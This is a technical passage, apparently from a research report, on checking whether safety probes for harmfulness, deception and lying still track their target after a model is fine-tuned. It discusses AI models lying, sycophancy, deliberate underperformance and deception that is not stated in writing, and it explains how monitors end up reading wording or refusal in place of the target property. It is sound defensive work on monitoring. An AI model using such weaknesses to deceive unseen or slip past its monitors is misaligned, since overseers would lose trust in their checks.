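With c = 0.37, this gives 0.75 for five wordings, 0.85 for ten and 0.92 for twenty. The formula assumes the wordings are all equally similar to one another, which real ones won't be, but it shows why one or two are too few.

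Small processing choices also matter. Noël scored 12 versions of the method that all fitted the published description but differed in details such as which tokens to drop before averaging and whether to shorten long prompts. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the scores, more than any other single factor. A refit should therefore first use the old probe's prompts, wording and processing unchanged. The developer can then use improved data to fit new probes to both the old and the fine-tuned model, so that the data and the model don't change at the same time.

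### Traces that fine-tuning leaves in the activations

Some leaks are not visible in the text at all. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector δ to every activation. If both classes come from the fine-tuned model, the difference between their averages is still μ₁ − μ₀. But if only the positive examples come from that model and the negative ones come from the original, the difference becomes

(μ₁ − μ₀) + δ

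and a probe can separate the classes by reading δ.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects with those of their originals on the first five tokens of unrelated web text. The average difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. Adding this difference to the activations during generation made the models write text resembling their fine-tuning data. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace, though in some cases the model then learned the intended behaviour less well.

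The safest approach is to run both classes through the same checkpoint. If that isn't possible, the developer can run unrelated, neutral texts through both checkpoints and score the activations with the probe. If the probe separates one checkpoint's activations from the other's, it is at least partly detecting the checkpoint.

Overlap between the fine-tuning data and the probe data can cause leakage even when only one checkpoint is used. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) gave famous people made-up names and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on facts about them in six successive batches. A probe could then tell names in the first batch from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for names left out of the probe's training data. On average, the activations also separated names the model had trained on from names it hadn't.

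A safety fine-tune could create the same leak. If its training data covers the topics of the harmful probe prompts but not those of the harmless ones, the refit probe could detect familiarity instead of harm. Deleting exact duplicates may not be enough. In a two-stage version where both stages covered every person but used different questions, probes were only about 60% accurate at identifying which stage had contained a particular question. The strong signal was for the person, so a developer should check for shared topics and names as well as shared sentences. Holding out some names from the probe's training doesn't reveal the problem, because the signal carried over to new names.

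A better check is to include familiar and unfamiliar texts in both classes. Slocum and colleagues did this when they looked for a probe that could tell implanted falsehoods from true statements. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and included another 20 facts that they did not implant. Because some of the implanted facts were true, a fact's presence in the fine-tuning data was a poor guide to whether it was false. Without the implanted true facts, the probe detected some of the more plausible false facts more easily, which suggests that it was partly using traces of the fine-tuning.

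### Judges that read the same words

Developers often have a language model label the examples, and its labels may depend on the same words that the probe reads. Suppose the labeling model marks an answer as deceptive only when the written reasoning behind it states an intention to deceive. It will then label deceptive answers without such a statement "honest". Smith and colleagues point out that these labels cannot distinguish a probe that detects deception from one that detects it only when the model puts it into words. A refit probe could score perfectly on them just by detecting the stated intention.

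Evidence from outside the transcript helps, such as the correct answer or the model's answer to a neutral question. Hopkins and colleagues gave their judge this kind of evidence. Their original labels for sycophancy had counted any change of answer towards the user's view, but models sometimes change their answers at random, and the judge rejected many of these cases.

The judge's instructions still affect which property the labels record. Hopkins and colleagues told their judge, GPT-5, to compare an answer's content with the evidence and not to infer intent. Its labels therefore record contradictions, which is a narrower property than trying to mislead someone. They also compared the judge with a human annotator, usually on ten examples per category. GPT-5's labels matched the annotator's on all the sycophancy examples but only 60% of those involving games. These percentages are rough with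 so few examples, but the gap is large enough to justify checking each category separately.

### Holding out whole kinds of example

Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings, including false factual statements, deliberate underperformance and misleading explanations of an answer. The team used LoRA to fine-tune Gemma 3 models on half of the lie types to judge whether they had lied, then tested the models on the other half.

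On the types of lie included in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other types, it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without any fine-tuning. Adding more types of lie to the training data didn't close the gap. Transfer seemed to depend on surface similarity. A detector trained on models denying that they could produce text art also worked on models underperforming at chess, but one trained on factual lies did not work on role-play.

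These detectors were fine-tuned language models, so linear probes may score differently. Some of the labels may also be wrong, since playing a role such as company spokesperson might change what the model believes. Still, the experiment shows that a detector can learn the form of the examples even when the lies are the model's own. A random split would not have revealed this, because the detector would have scored 0.95.

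When refitting a probe, the developer should hold out entire lie types, sources or templates, and make every other choice without using them. Tsatsos, for example, chose the layer for each XSTest probe without using the held-out prompt groups. Choosing the layer that scored best on those groups would have leaked information about their labels into the probe.

### The text-only baseline

A text-only baseline estimates how much of a probe's performance could be explained by the prompts' wording alone. Tsatsos represented each prompt by its word counts, giving less weight to words that appear in many prompts, and trained the same kind of classifier as the probe on these counts, using the same training groups. He also tried word pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and prompt length.

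Character sequences worked best on XSTest, with an AUROC of 0.728, compared with 0.679 for single words and 0.508 for length. Tsatsos then tested the probes and the character classifier, all trained on XSTest, on alarming but benign prompts and toxic prompts from OR-Bench. The character classifier scored 0.640 on this test.

| Base model | XSTest probe | Margin over text | OR-Bench probe | Margin over text |
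|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.15 | 0.747 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.18 | 0.669 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.17 | 0.702 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.20 | 0.840 | 0.20 |

The probe's margin over the text classifier ranged from 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest, but from 0.03 to 0.20 on OR-Bench. For Llama-3.1-8B, the uncertainty intervals of the probe and the text classifier overlapped. Alarming words appear in both classes of XSTest, which puts a classifier based on word counts at a disadvantage, so a large margin there doesn't guarantee one on other datasets.

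On some test sets, a probe can barely outscore a classifier that uses only word counts. Noël examined 400 prompts that several studies had used to score evaluation-awareness probes and found that word counts alone separated the classes with an AUROC of 0.993. A high score on that set is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects anything beyond the words themselves.

When the prompts are fixed, the baseline is the same for every checkpoint, so the developer needs to calculate it only once. If the refit probe's margin over the baseline is much smaller than the old probe's, the refit may rely more on wording. A steady margin is less informative, because the refit probe could have switched to a correlate that isn't visible in the words, such as whether the model is about to refuse.

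The right baseline also depends on the property. A powerful language model that reads the text is the right baseline for a model-state property but an unfair one for a text property, because the text then contains everything needed for the label. Hopkins and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B could detect its own lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when they simply asked it. Models generally did better when asked about another AI's transcript than about themselves, which suggests that the evidence was mostly in the text. On transcripts like these, even a probe with an AUROC of 0.98 might detect only what an outside reader could.

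### When text cues are legitimate evidence

A monitor can use the words in a text as evidence. If a model writes in its reasoning that it plans to mislead the user, the monitor should raise an alarm. If the monitor screens requests for help with cyberattacks, the name of a piece of malware is relevant, but it shouldn't be enough to decide the label alone. Wang and colleagues' probes gave alarming words too much weight and flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest.

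A cue is a problem when it won't be present in real use, or when the developer claims that the probe reads something beyond it. A system prompt that orders the model to lie is fair evidence if customers can write such prompts, but not if it exists only in the experiment. Smith and colleagues accept written reasoning as a sound source of labels for current models, but warn that future models may deceive without writing down their intentions. A deception monitor should therefore be scored both with and without the revealing text, to estimate how well it works when the model reveals its deception in writing and when it doesn't.

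If a text-only classifier matches the probe on incoming requests, the developer could use the classifier instead. It doesn't read the model's activations, so fine-tuning can't change its scores, and it wouldn't need a refit.

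## Comparing the old and new probes on the same inputs

Good refit data makes it less likely that a probe learns a correlate, but the developer still has to check what the probe learned. Comparing the frozen and refit probes' AUROCs isn't enough. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, the frozen probe's score fell about twice as far as the refit probe's. The paper interprets this gap as a sign that the frozen probe's weights had become less compatible with later checkpoints, but notes that the gap doesn't distinguish rotation from lost information. The gap also doesn't show whether the two probes flagged the same inputs.

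### One test set, three probes

The developer records three scores for each text in a fixed set that was not used to fit either probe or the alignment map.

| Probe | Model that reads the text |
|---|---|
| Old | Old |
| Realigned | New |
| Refit | New |

The realigned and refit probes are applied to the same activations, so a difference between their outputs comes from the new fit or from errors in the map. If they agree with each other but not with the old probe, the model probably processes the text differently after fine-tuning.

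The two probes' scores are on different scales, so each probe needs its own threshold, set to flag the same share of harmless texts. The developer can also compare rankings without a threshold, but should do this separately for harmful and harmless texts. Any two accurate probes rank most harmful texts above most harmless ones, which is enough to make their scores correlate across the whole set.

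With several checkpoints, one can apply every probe to every checkpoint. *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026) did this with a probe on models' tool calls, and AUROC stayed between 0.948 and 0.986 across three checkpoints. But on a different dataset, the AUROC of such a probe on Qwen3-8B fell to 0.770. High scores for every pairing of probe and checkpoint show that the probes are interchangeable on that dataset, but the probes could all be relying on the same correlate of the property.

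Two probes can also give similar readings when their weights are far apart. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied truth probes under emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning on harmful examples makes a model behave badly much more widely. On Llama-3.3-70B, the probes fit before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of about 0.58, an angle of about 55 degrees. The refit probe showed that false statements about historical atrocities had moved 0.28 of the way from the average false statement to the average true one. Probes trained on the original models showed equal or larger shifts. These shifts are group averages, so the probes could still have scored individual statements differently.

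### Agreement beyond chance

Two accurate probes agree on most inputs whatever they track. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected from two independent probes that flag the same shares of inputs:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Suppose the old and refit probes each score 1,000 requests, half of them harmful. Each is 95% accurate, with 25 misses and 25 false alarms, but they never make a mistake on the same request.

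| | Refit flags | Refit passes |
|---|---|---|
| **Old flags** | 450 | 50 |
| **Old passes** | 50 | 450 |

The probes agree on 90% of requests. Each flags half of the requests, so the agreement expected by chance is 50% and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80. This is the lowest kappa possible for two probes with these error counts, even though it sounds high.

*Error consistency* is a more informative version that applies the same formula to whether each probe was right or wrong. It comes from *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compared the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people. In the example, the probes are both right on 900 requests and both wrong on none, so the observed agreement is still 0.90. Two independent probes that are each 95% accurate would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 of requests. Error consistency is therefore (0.90 − 0.905) / 0.095 = −0.05, slightly below chance.

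| Errors in common, out of 50 | Agreement | Kappa on flags | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| 30 | 96% | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret these values as rates of copying. Suppose two classifiers are equally accurate, and one copies some of its right-or-wrong outcomes from the other and produces the rest independently. Error consistency is the share it copies. The middle row is what one would see if the refit probe copied 58% of the old probe's outcomes.

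Error consistency is harder to interpret when the probes differ in accuracy. Suppose the refit probe makes 10 errors, all of them among the old probe's 50. It has corrected 40 mistakes and introduced none, yet error consistency is 0.32, the highest value those two accuracies allow. The value is zero if one probe makes no errors and undefined if neither does.

Error consistency is also noisy because it depends on a small number of mistakes. Klein, Meven and colleagues recommend resampling the test inputs to get a confidence interval. In their simulations, the interval still spanned about 0.2 with 400 inputs, and very accurate classifiers needed more inputs. For the middle row above, the interval would run from roughly 0.46 to 0.69.

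The direction of the disagreements matters too. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compared two automatic classifiers that judged whether models' written reasoning was faithful. On one group of 2,034 cases, the classifiers agreed on 56.5% and kappa was only 0.06. The paper also reports McNemar's test, which checks whether disagreements run mostly one way:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

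b counts the cases that only one classifier labelled positive, and c those that only the other did. McNemar's test gave 877 with about 885 disagreements, so nearly all of them ran in the same direction, and one classifier gave the positive label much more often. Between two probes, that pattern would suggest a difference in thresholds. In the 95% example, b and c are both 50, so the test gives zero even though the probes share no errors.

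Kappa has critics, especially where one class is rare, as harmful requests usually are in real traffic. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) calls it a poor estimator and cites work favouring an alternative, G, which for two classes is twice the observed agreement minus 1. Suppose each probe flags 100 of 10,000 requests, with 50 requests flagged by both. Kappa is then 0.49 and G is 0.98. For a monitor, kappa seems the better description here, since each probe flags only half of the requests the other flags. Reporting how many requests were flagged by both probes, only the old one, only the new one, and neither avoids having to choose between the two statistics.

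All of these figures need a baseline, because two probes fitted to the same model on different training samples will also disagree somewhat. If the old and refit probes agree about as well as those two probes do, there is little sign of drift.

### The reverse test

The developer can also run the refit probe on the old model. This needs a map in the opposite direction, which turns each old activation into an estimate of the new one. If B is that map's matrix, m and m′ are the average old and new activations, and w′ and b′ are the refit probe's weights and constant, then

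score = w′·(B(h − m) + m′) + b′

The developer compares this score with the old probe's on the same old activations.

The reverse test is most useful for model-state properties. An old deception probe and a refit one may give different results for a statement because fine-tuning changed what the model believes. Running both probes on the old model rules out that explanation and lets the developer use the old model's labels.

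However, a refit probe can pass the reverse test even if it no longer tracks the same property. In the earlier two-signal example, where fine-tuning strengthened refusal, the refit probe scored 0.195 on the new model's conflict set. With a perfect map, the same weights would score 0.915 on the old model's conflict set, close to the old probe's 0.959, because the refusal signal was still weak in the old model. The developer therefore needs results from both models.

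### Naming the likely correlates

A test set of ordinary data contains few inputs on which the target and a correlate differ, so the developer has to choose which correlates to test and then look for such inputs. The fine-tuning data is a good place to start looking for correlates, because training tends to strengthen whatever signals help the model produce the rewarded behaviour, and some of these will coincide with the target.

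| What fine-tuning rewarded | Likely correlate | Inputs for the conflict set |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Being about to refuse | Harmless requests the model refuses, harmful ones it answers |
| Stock refusal sentences | Alarming words | Harmless requests with alarming words, harmful ones in mild language |
| Playing a historical character | What the character would assert | Falsehoods the character would accept, truths the character would reject |

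The second row draws on *Refuse without Refusal*, which split each refusal used in safety training into a stock apology and an explanation. Training on the apology made models rely on superficial cues such as "shoot" or "blow up", and training on explanations alone reduced false refusals. A developer who knows the fine-tuning data contained many stock apologies should test the refit probe on harmless requests containing these cue words.

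Sturgeon and colleagues built the statements for the third row. For each of 15 historical characters, they wrote 120 falsehoods the character would have believed, such as the claim that the luminiferous aether transmits light, and 120 truths the character would have rejected. They also wrote falsehoods the character would not have believed, on the same topics.

In their results, the believed falsehoods scored 0.43 on Llama-3.3-70B after fine-tuning on a character's answers, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. That was a change of 0.05 from the original model's score. Someone who saw only the refit probe might conclude that the training had moved these falsehoods almost halfway to "true".

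Disagreements between the probes can suggest further correlates. The developer can score a large pool of unlabelled texts with both probes, sort by the difference in rank, and read the texts at each end. Any correlate found this way needs to be tested on a fresh conflict set, because the texts used to find it will appear to confirm it.

### A conflict set for harmfulness and refusal

Zhao and colleagues used examples where harmfulness and refusal conflict to distinguish the harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction from the refusal signal at the end of the prompt. At each position, they found one cluster of activations from harmful requests the model refused and another from harmless requests it answered. They then checked which cluster was nearer to the activations from harmful requests the model answered, and did the same for harmless requests it refused.

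A developer can use the same two kinds of exception to test a refit probe. The harmful requests that the new model answers are the positives, and the harmless ones it refuses are the negatives. A probe that tracks harmfulness should have a high AUROC on this set, while one that tracks refusal should score below 0.5.

The exceptions can be scarce. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, ran 410 harmful and 638 harmless prompts through 15 models. The models refused 198 to 340 of the harmful prompts and 23 to 123 of the harmless ones. With only 23 negatives and 100 positives, an AUROC near 0.5 would be uncertain by about ±0.13.

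Many studies count a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". Mishra and colleagues had a language model read 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method had counted as answers. Only 13 gave harmful help, and most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in different words. A conflict set built by matching phrases would therefore contain many "answered" requests that the model had partly or wholly refused, and a refusal probe would look better on it than it should. To avoid this, a person or a capable model has to judge the full replies.

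The set should also cover several kinds of harm. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions may vary between risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. If most of the answered harmful requests concern fraud and most of the refused harmless ones concern weapons, the probe could succeed or fail because of topic. Results from one layer may not hold at another, because the angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions changes with depth. *HARC* found this in two models and then in five model families.

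Some kinds of fine-tuning make conflict examples easy to find. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful requests, the models' internal representation of harmfulness barely changed, so most harmful requests are conflict examples after that kind of training. HARC instead trains the two signals to move together, so conflict examples should be rarer and a refit probe harder to test.

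### Holding harm fixed

Another way to separate harmfulness from refusal is to take only harmful requests and compute the probe's AUROC for refusal, which is the chance that a refused request scores above an answered one. A probe that tracks only harmfulness might be expected to have an AUROC of 0.5.

Mishra and colleagues calculated this for Latent Guard, a monitor by Zhao and colleagues that compares a prompt's activations with the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. The table shows the median across models.

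| Measure | Last instruction token | Last token before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for refusal, harmful prompts | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| AUROC for refusal, harmless prompts | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| The same, harmful prompts that other models refuse equally often | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| The same, harmless prompts that other models refuse equally often | 0.62 | 0.80 |

The monitor's score of 0.71 doesn't show that it was tracking refusal. A word-count classifier that never saw the model's activations scored 0.62 on the same harmful prompts, because blatantly harmful requests are easier to detect and more likely to be refused. Comparing prompts that other models refuse at the same rate removes much of this effect and lowers the monitor's score at the instruction token to 0.59. A strong link to the model's own refusals remains at the token before the reply.

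Their main statistic avoids the problem by comparing two models, and a developer could adapt it to two checkpoints. Take only the prompts that exactly one checkpoint refuses. Let π be the old probe's AUROC for the old model's refusals on these prompts, and π′ the refit probe's AUROC for the new model's refusals. Then

Π = π + π′ − 1

If both probes rank the prompts identically, for example by harmfulness, then π′ = 1 − π and Π is zero. If each probe follows its own model's refusals, Π is positive. Across pairs of models, Mishra and colleagues found a median Π of 0.04 at the instruction token and 0.23 at the token before the reply. Calculating Π requires some prompts that only the old model refuses and some that only the new one refuses, so it can't be used if fine-tuning only added refusals.

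The amount of refit data also affects what a probe measures. Mishra and colleagues fitted linear probes at the token before the reply, using varied harmful prompts and many harmless ones that sound harmful. On a set of reworded prompts, Π fell from 0.25 with 100 examples per class to 0.18 with 500 and 0.12 with 2,000. Adding more labels of this kind evidently made the probe track refusal less closely.

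The models refused 32% of the harmful reworded prompts. With thresholds set to give the same number of false alarms, the 2,000-example probe caught 30%, and Latent Guard caught 23% at the instruction token and 44% at the token before the reply. Part of the gain at the later token came from near-refusals that phrase matching had missed. A probe that tracks refusal might be a reasonable choice for a developer who only wants to catch more harmful requests, but it would be a poor independent check on a model that has stopped refusing.

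### Klein's three measures

Ayal Klein, who was not part of the error-consistency team, carried out the most systematic comparison of equally accurate probes. Let T be the target property and N a named property that correlates with it, each 0 or 1, and let s be the probe's score. Klein defines three measures of how much s depends on N.

- **Leakage** holds the target fixed. Among inputs with T = 1, one finds how far the probe's AUROC for N is from 0.5, does the same for T = 0, and averages the two distances.
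- **The conflict score** is the AUROC for T on inputs where T and N differ.
- **Edit sensitivity** is the average change in s when an edit to the text flips N but not T, divided by the average gap in score between the two target classes. A value of 0 means no net effect. A value of 1 means that flipping the correlate moves the score as far as changing the target class. The sign is positive if the score moves the way the training correlation would predict.

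The measures can disagree. In Klein's proof, T + 0.5N has a perfect conflict score of 1, but it also has the maximum leakage of 0.5 and an edit sensitivity of 0.5. A probe that read only the reverse of N would also get a perfect conflict score, so Klein treats the conflict score as a stress test, not as proof that a probe is valid.

Klein tested four pairs of target and correlate on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In the main experiments, the correlate matched the target in 90% of training examples. For each pair and model, Klein fitted 70 ordinary linear probes, varying the layer, the fitting method and its settings. People wrote the edits for the restaurant reviews, and a language model wrote the other edits. Language models also judged the edits in two checks, which filtered out those that changed more than intended.

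The table gives edit sensitivity for Qwen. The range covers probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best, within a margin of 0.01. The last three columns give the sensitivity of the probe that each selection rule picked, averaged over three training samples.

| Target | Correlate | Range among equally accurate probes | Picked by AUROC | Picked by conflict score | Picked by conflict score, correlate-removed probes included |
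|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a restaurant's service | Opinion of its food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Negative product review | Negation words | 0.03–0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Negative product review | First-person words | 0.11–0.22 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Equally accurate probes differed by up to several-fold in how much their scores moved when unrelated content was rewritten. For some of the restaurant probes, rewriting only a review's comments about the food moved the "service" score most of the way to the opposite class. Gemma's probes varied similarly, from 0.25 to 0.63 on restaurants and from 0.11 to 0.33 on occupations.

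AUROC did not reliably predict which probes were sensitive to edits. Its rank correlation with edit sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings. Checking that a probe responds to the target didn't identify the sensitive probes either, because every restaurant probe with near-best AUROC responded strongly when an edit changed the opinion of the service, including those that also responded strongly to the food.

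The main cause was the correlation in the probe's training data. First-person words have almost no natural connection with negative reviews, while negation words are about twice as common in negative reviews as in positive ones. Yet when Klein gave both the same 90% match in training, probes relied more on the first-person words, with a median sensitivity of 0.12 to 0.17 compared with 0.05 to 0.06. When the training data had no correlation, the net effect nearly disappeared in the occupation and product-review settings, but some of it remained for restaurants on Qwen, where the directions for opinions of service and food were close together.

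Choosing the probe with the highest conflict score on development data reduced sensitivity wherever the usual choice had been sensitive, and lowered AUROC by no more than 0.012 on average. This method requires labels for the correlate but no edited texts. Klein also fitted probes after removing the directions along which activations varied with the correlate within each class. When these probes were added to the candidates, one of them always had the highest conflict score. Choosing it reduced sensitivity in every setting and lowered AUROC by at most 0.007 on average.

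The edits are the weakest part of the evidence. The two judges often disagreed, and two other language models rated 12% to 22% of a sample of the accepted negation edits as garbled or as changing the opinion or a fact. But the rankings of the probes hardly changed under different filters, so the comparison between probes is more reliable than the exact values.

Klein used only frozen models, so applying these measures before and after fine-tuning extends the study. The developer would run the same texts and edits through both models and calculate all three measures for the old probe on the old model and the refit probe on the new one. Edit sensitivity suits this comparison because dividing by the class gap removes the scale of the scores. A rise in sensitivity would point to a change in the model if both probes were trained on the same texts and labels. If the refit data was different, correlations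 in that data could have caused the rise.

Refusal is harder to flip with an edit than gender or negation, because it depends on the model. A persuasive framing might turn a refusal into an answer on the new checkpoint and make no difference on the old one. The developer has to check the replies from each model and keep only the edits that had the intended effect.

### Comparing the inputs that score highest

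Conflict sets test only the correlates the developer thought of. Reading the highest-scoring inputs for each probe can reveal others. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026) gives a reason to expect that these inputs may change even when the underlying directions don't.

They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Each feature tends to correspond to a recognisable concept. They trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on six base models, allowing 100 features per activation, and applied them to the chat versions. The dictionaries still reconstructed the chat models' activations well, with a total quality loss of about 7% to 8%.

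The team then looked at the 13% to 17% of tokens where the two models' activations differed most, with a cosine below 0.9. The old dictionary could still describe the chat model's activations there, but with different features. Of the features active in either model on a token, typically only 10% to 50% were active in both. The team calls this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning keeps the old features but changes when they are active.

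To study refusal in Gemma-2-2B, the team listed the 64 features whose activation rose most on harmful prompts compared with harmless ones, once for the base model and once for the chat model. Only five features appeared on both lists. Some of that difference may come from the prompt format, because the base model received plain text and the chat model received its chat format.

If a feature can become active in new contexts, so can a probe's direction. The old and refit probes could therefore have similar weights after realignment and still respond to different texts. The developer can check this by running several thousand unlabelled prompts from ordinary traffic through both models and listing the 100 that score highest on each probe. The overlap between the lists again needs to be compared with a baseline from two refits on the same model. The texts that appear on only one list are more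 informative than the overlap. If those unique to the refit probe are mostly harmless requests that the new model refuses, the probe may well be tracking refusal.

### What a disagreement can mean

The old probe is sometimes wrong, so a refit probe that disagrees with it may be better. For example, Tsatsos's base-model probes often flagged benign prompts that sound harmful. A refit probe that didn't flag these prompts would disagree with the old one on the inputs where it had improved. A developer who chose the refit with the highest agreement with the old probe would reject it.

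To tell a correction from drift, someone should label a sample of the disagreements without seeing either probe's score. For a yes-or-no text property, exactly one probe is right on each disagreement. In the 95% example, each probe would be right on 50 of the 100 disagreements, so the totals would not show which is better. The developer should then split the cases by whether the correlate matches the target.

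| Where the refit probe is wrong and the old one right | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Mostly on conflict examples | The refit probe relies more on that correlate |
| Equally often on conflict and other examples | Noise, or a correlate not yet named |
| Mostly on texts close to either threshold | Noise, or a difference in thresholds |
| Hardly anywhere | The refit probe has corrected old errors |

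Because conflict examples are rare in ordinary data, the comparison should use error rates within each group, not raw counts.

When the property is a state of the model, the old and new probes can disagree on the same input and both be right, because fine-tuning may have changed that state. The developer therefore needs labels from each model's own behaviour and should count only the disagreements that those labels don't explain.

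## Testing whether the model uses the direction the probe found

Conflict sets and edited texts show what a probe's score responds to, but not whether the model uses the same information to produce its answer. To find out, a developer has to change the activations along the probe's direction while the model runs and see what happens to the output.

### Removal, steering and patching

Let u be the probe's direction scaled to length 1, so that u·h is the component of an activation h along u. Three interventions change only this component.

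Removal subtracts it:

new h = h − (u·h)u

Steering adds a chosen multiple α of the direction:

new h = h + αu

Patching replaces the component with its value from another input, whose activation is k:

new h = h + (u·k − u·h)u

In each case, the developer runs the model up to the chosen layer, edits the activation and lets the later layers compute the output from it. The developer must fit the probe to the same activations that are edited. *Refit the Probe* warns that some software returns the last layer's activations only after a normalisation step, so a developer can easily fit the probe to one set of activations and edit another.

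Suppose activations have two coordinates, and the model refuses a request if the coordinates sum to more than zero. A harmful request produces the activation (4, 2) and a harmless one produces (−3, 1). The probe's direction is u = (0.6, 0.8), so the activations' components along u are 4 and −1. The table shows what happens to the harmful request.

| Edit | Calculation | New activation | Sum | Reply |
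|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | (4, 2) | 6 | Refuses |
| Remove u | (4, 2) − 4u | (1.6, −1.2) | 0.4 | Refuses |
| Patch u from the harmless request | (4, 2) − 5u | (1, −2) | −1 | Answers |
| Patch the whole activation | | (−3, 1) | −2 | Answers |

Removal fails to change the reply because it sets the component to zero, which is still higher than the harmless request's value of −1. Zero has no special meaning for the model, so a common variant sets the component to its average over many inputs instead. Steering with α = −5 would have the same effect on this request as the patch, but steering normally uses the same α for every input, while patching always uses a value the model produced.

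### What to measure and which controls to run

The behaviour a developer measures has to match the property the probe targets. If they edit a harmfulness direction and count refusals, a refusal direction may well change the count more, because it influences the reply more directly. Zhao and colleagues therefore also asked models whether requests were harmful, and editing the harmfulness direction changed the models' answers.

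Counting replies can miss a partial effect. In the example, removal reduced the sum from 6 to 0.4 without changing the reply. A continuous measure, such as the difference between the model's scores for two possible next words, would show this effect.

Any edit disturbs the model somewhat, so the developer should repeat the edit along random directions. The activations should vary as much along these directions as along the probe's, because removing a direction with almost no variation has almost no effect. *Refit the Probe* includes a case where activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, so the lack of effect there doesn't show whether the model uses the probe's direction.

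The developer should also make the same edit along the direction of a known correlate, such as refusal or prompt length. If that edit works equally well, the result isn't evidence that the probe found the target property rather than the correlate. Finally, the edited model should still answer unrelated questions normally, since a badly damaged model may also stop refusing.

| Test | What a clear effect supports | What no effect supports |
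|---|---|---|
| Removal | The model needs something along this direction | Little, unless a new probe also fails on the edited activations |
| Steering | Pushing along this direction is enough to change the output | Little, unless other directions work at the same strength |
| Patching | The difference between these inputs along this direction affects the output | The direction doesn't carry the difference at this layer, or another part of the model compensates |

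### Removal that leaves the information in place

Erasure tests go back to *Amnesic Probing*, in which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether the early language model BERT uses grammatical information to predict words. They fitted a probe, removed the directions it used, fitted another to what remained, and repeated this until new probes did no better than always guessing the most common class. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection.

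BERT predicted 94% of words correctly before anything was removed. Removing information about broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, reduced this to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it to 90%. Probes had 85% accuracy at detecting where phrases begin, but removing that information had almost no effect on word prediction. Across the six properties tested, a probe's accuracy was nearly unrelated to how much word prediction worsened after removal, although six is too few for a firm conclusion.

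Many later studies removed only the single direction that a probe found. *Refit the Probe* gives an example of why this is not enough. Suppose the model stores a property y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails but a new one can read y from the second coordinate. The model's performance collapses if it uses the first coordinate, even though y is still available, and stays the same if it uses the second, even though it depends entirely on y, so neither result shows whether the model needs the property.

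The paper's necessity test removes directions until a new probe fails, then compares the damage with the damage from removing the same number of random directions. The models had four layers and learned simple tasks, such as tracking whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s. On that task and a similar one, removing one direction eliminated at most 4.9% of the accuracy above chance. Removing the full set eliminated 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model, compared with at most 4% for random directions.

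This is a small study by one researcher, and none of its tasks involves harmfulness or deception. In pretrained models with 130 and 160 million parameters, new probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs, so the removal was usually incomplete. On a bracket-counting task, the procedure removed 100 of 128 dimensions, and removing 100 random ones also did heavy damage. The study gives good reason to refit a probe after removal, but it doesn't show how often a safety probe would pass the full test.

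### Erasing a property with less damage

Iterative projection removes so many directions that it can destroy unrelated information. *LEACE* (2023) gives an exact alternative, based on a proof that no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. This holds for the usual training losses, such as the one for logistic regression. The method makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible.

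For a property with two classes, the formula reduces to

new h = h − [w·(h − m) / (w·δ)] δ

where m is the overall average, δ is the difference between the class averages and w = Σ⁻¹δ is the best probe's weight vector from earlier. The method uses w to measure how far an activation lies towards one class, but subtracts along δ. Subtracting along w instead usually leaves part of the class difference in place, which helps explain why new probes recover after single-direction removal.

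In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated part of the original BERT experiment and also tested mean projection, a simpler method that removes directions between class averages. The table shows the results for grammatical relations, such as subject and object.

| Method | Directions removed | Word prediction | With random directions |
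|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 94.1% | |
| Iterative projection | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
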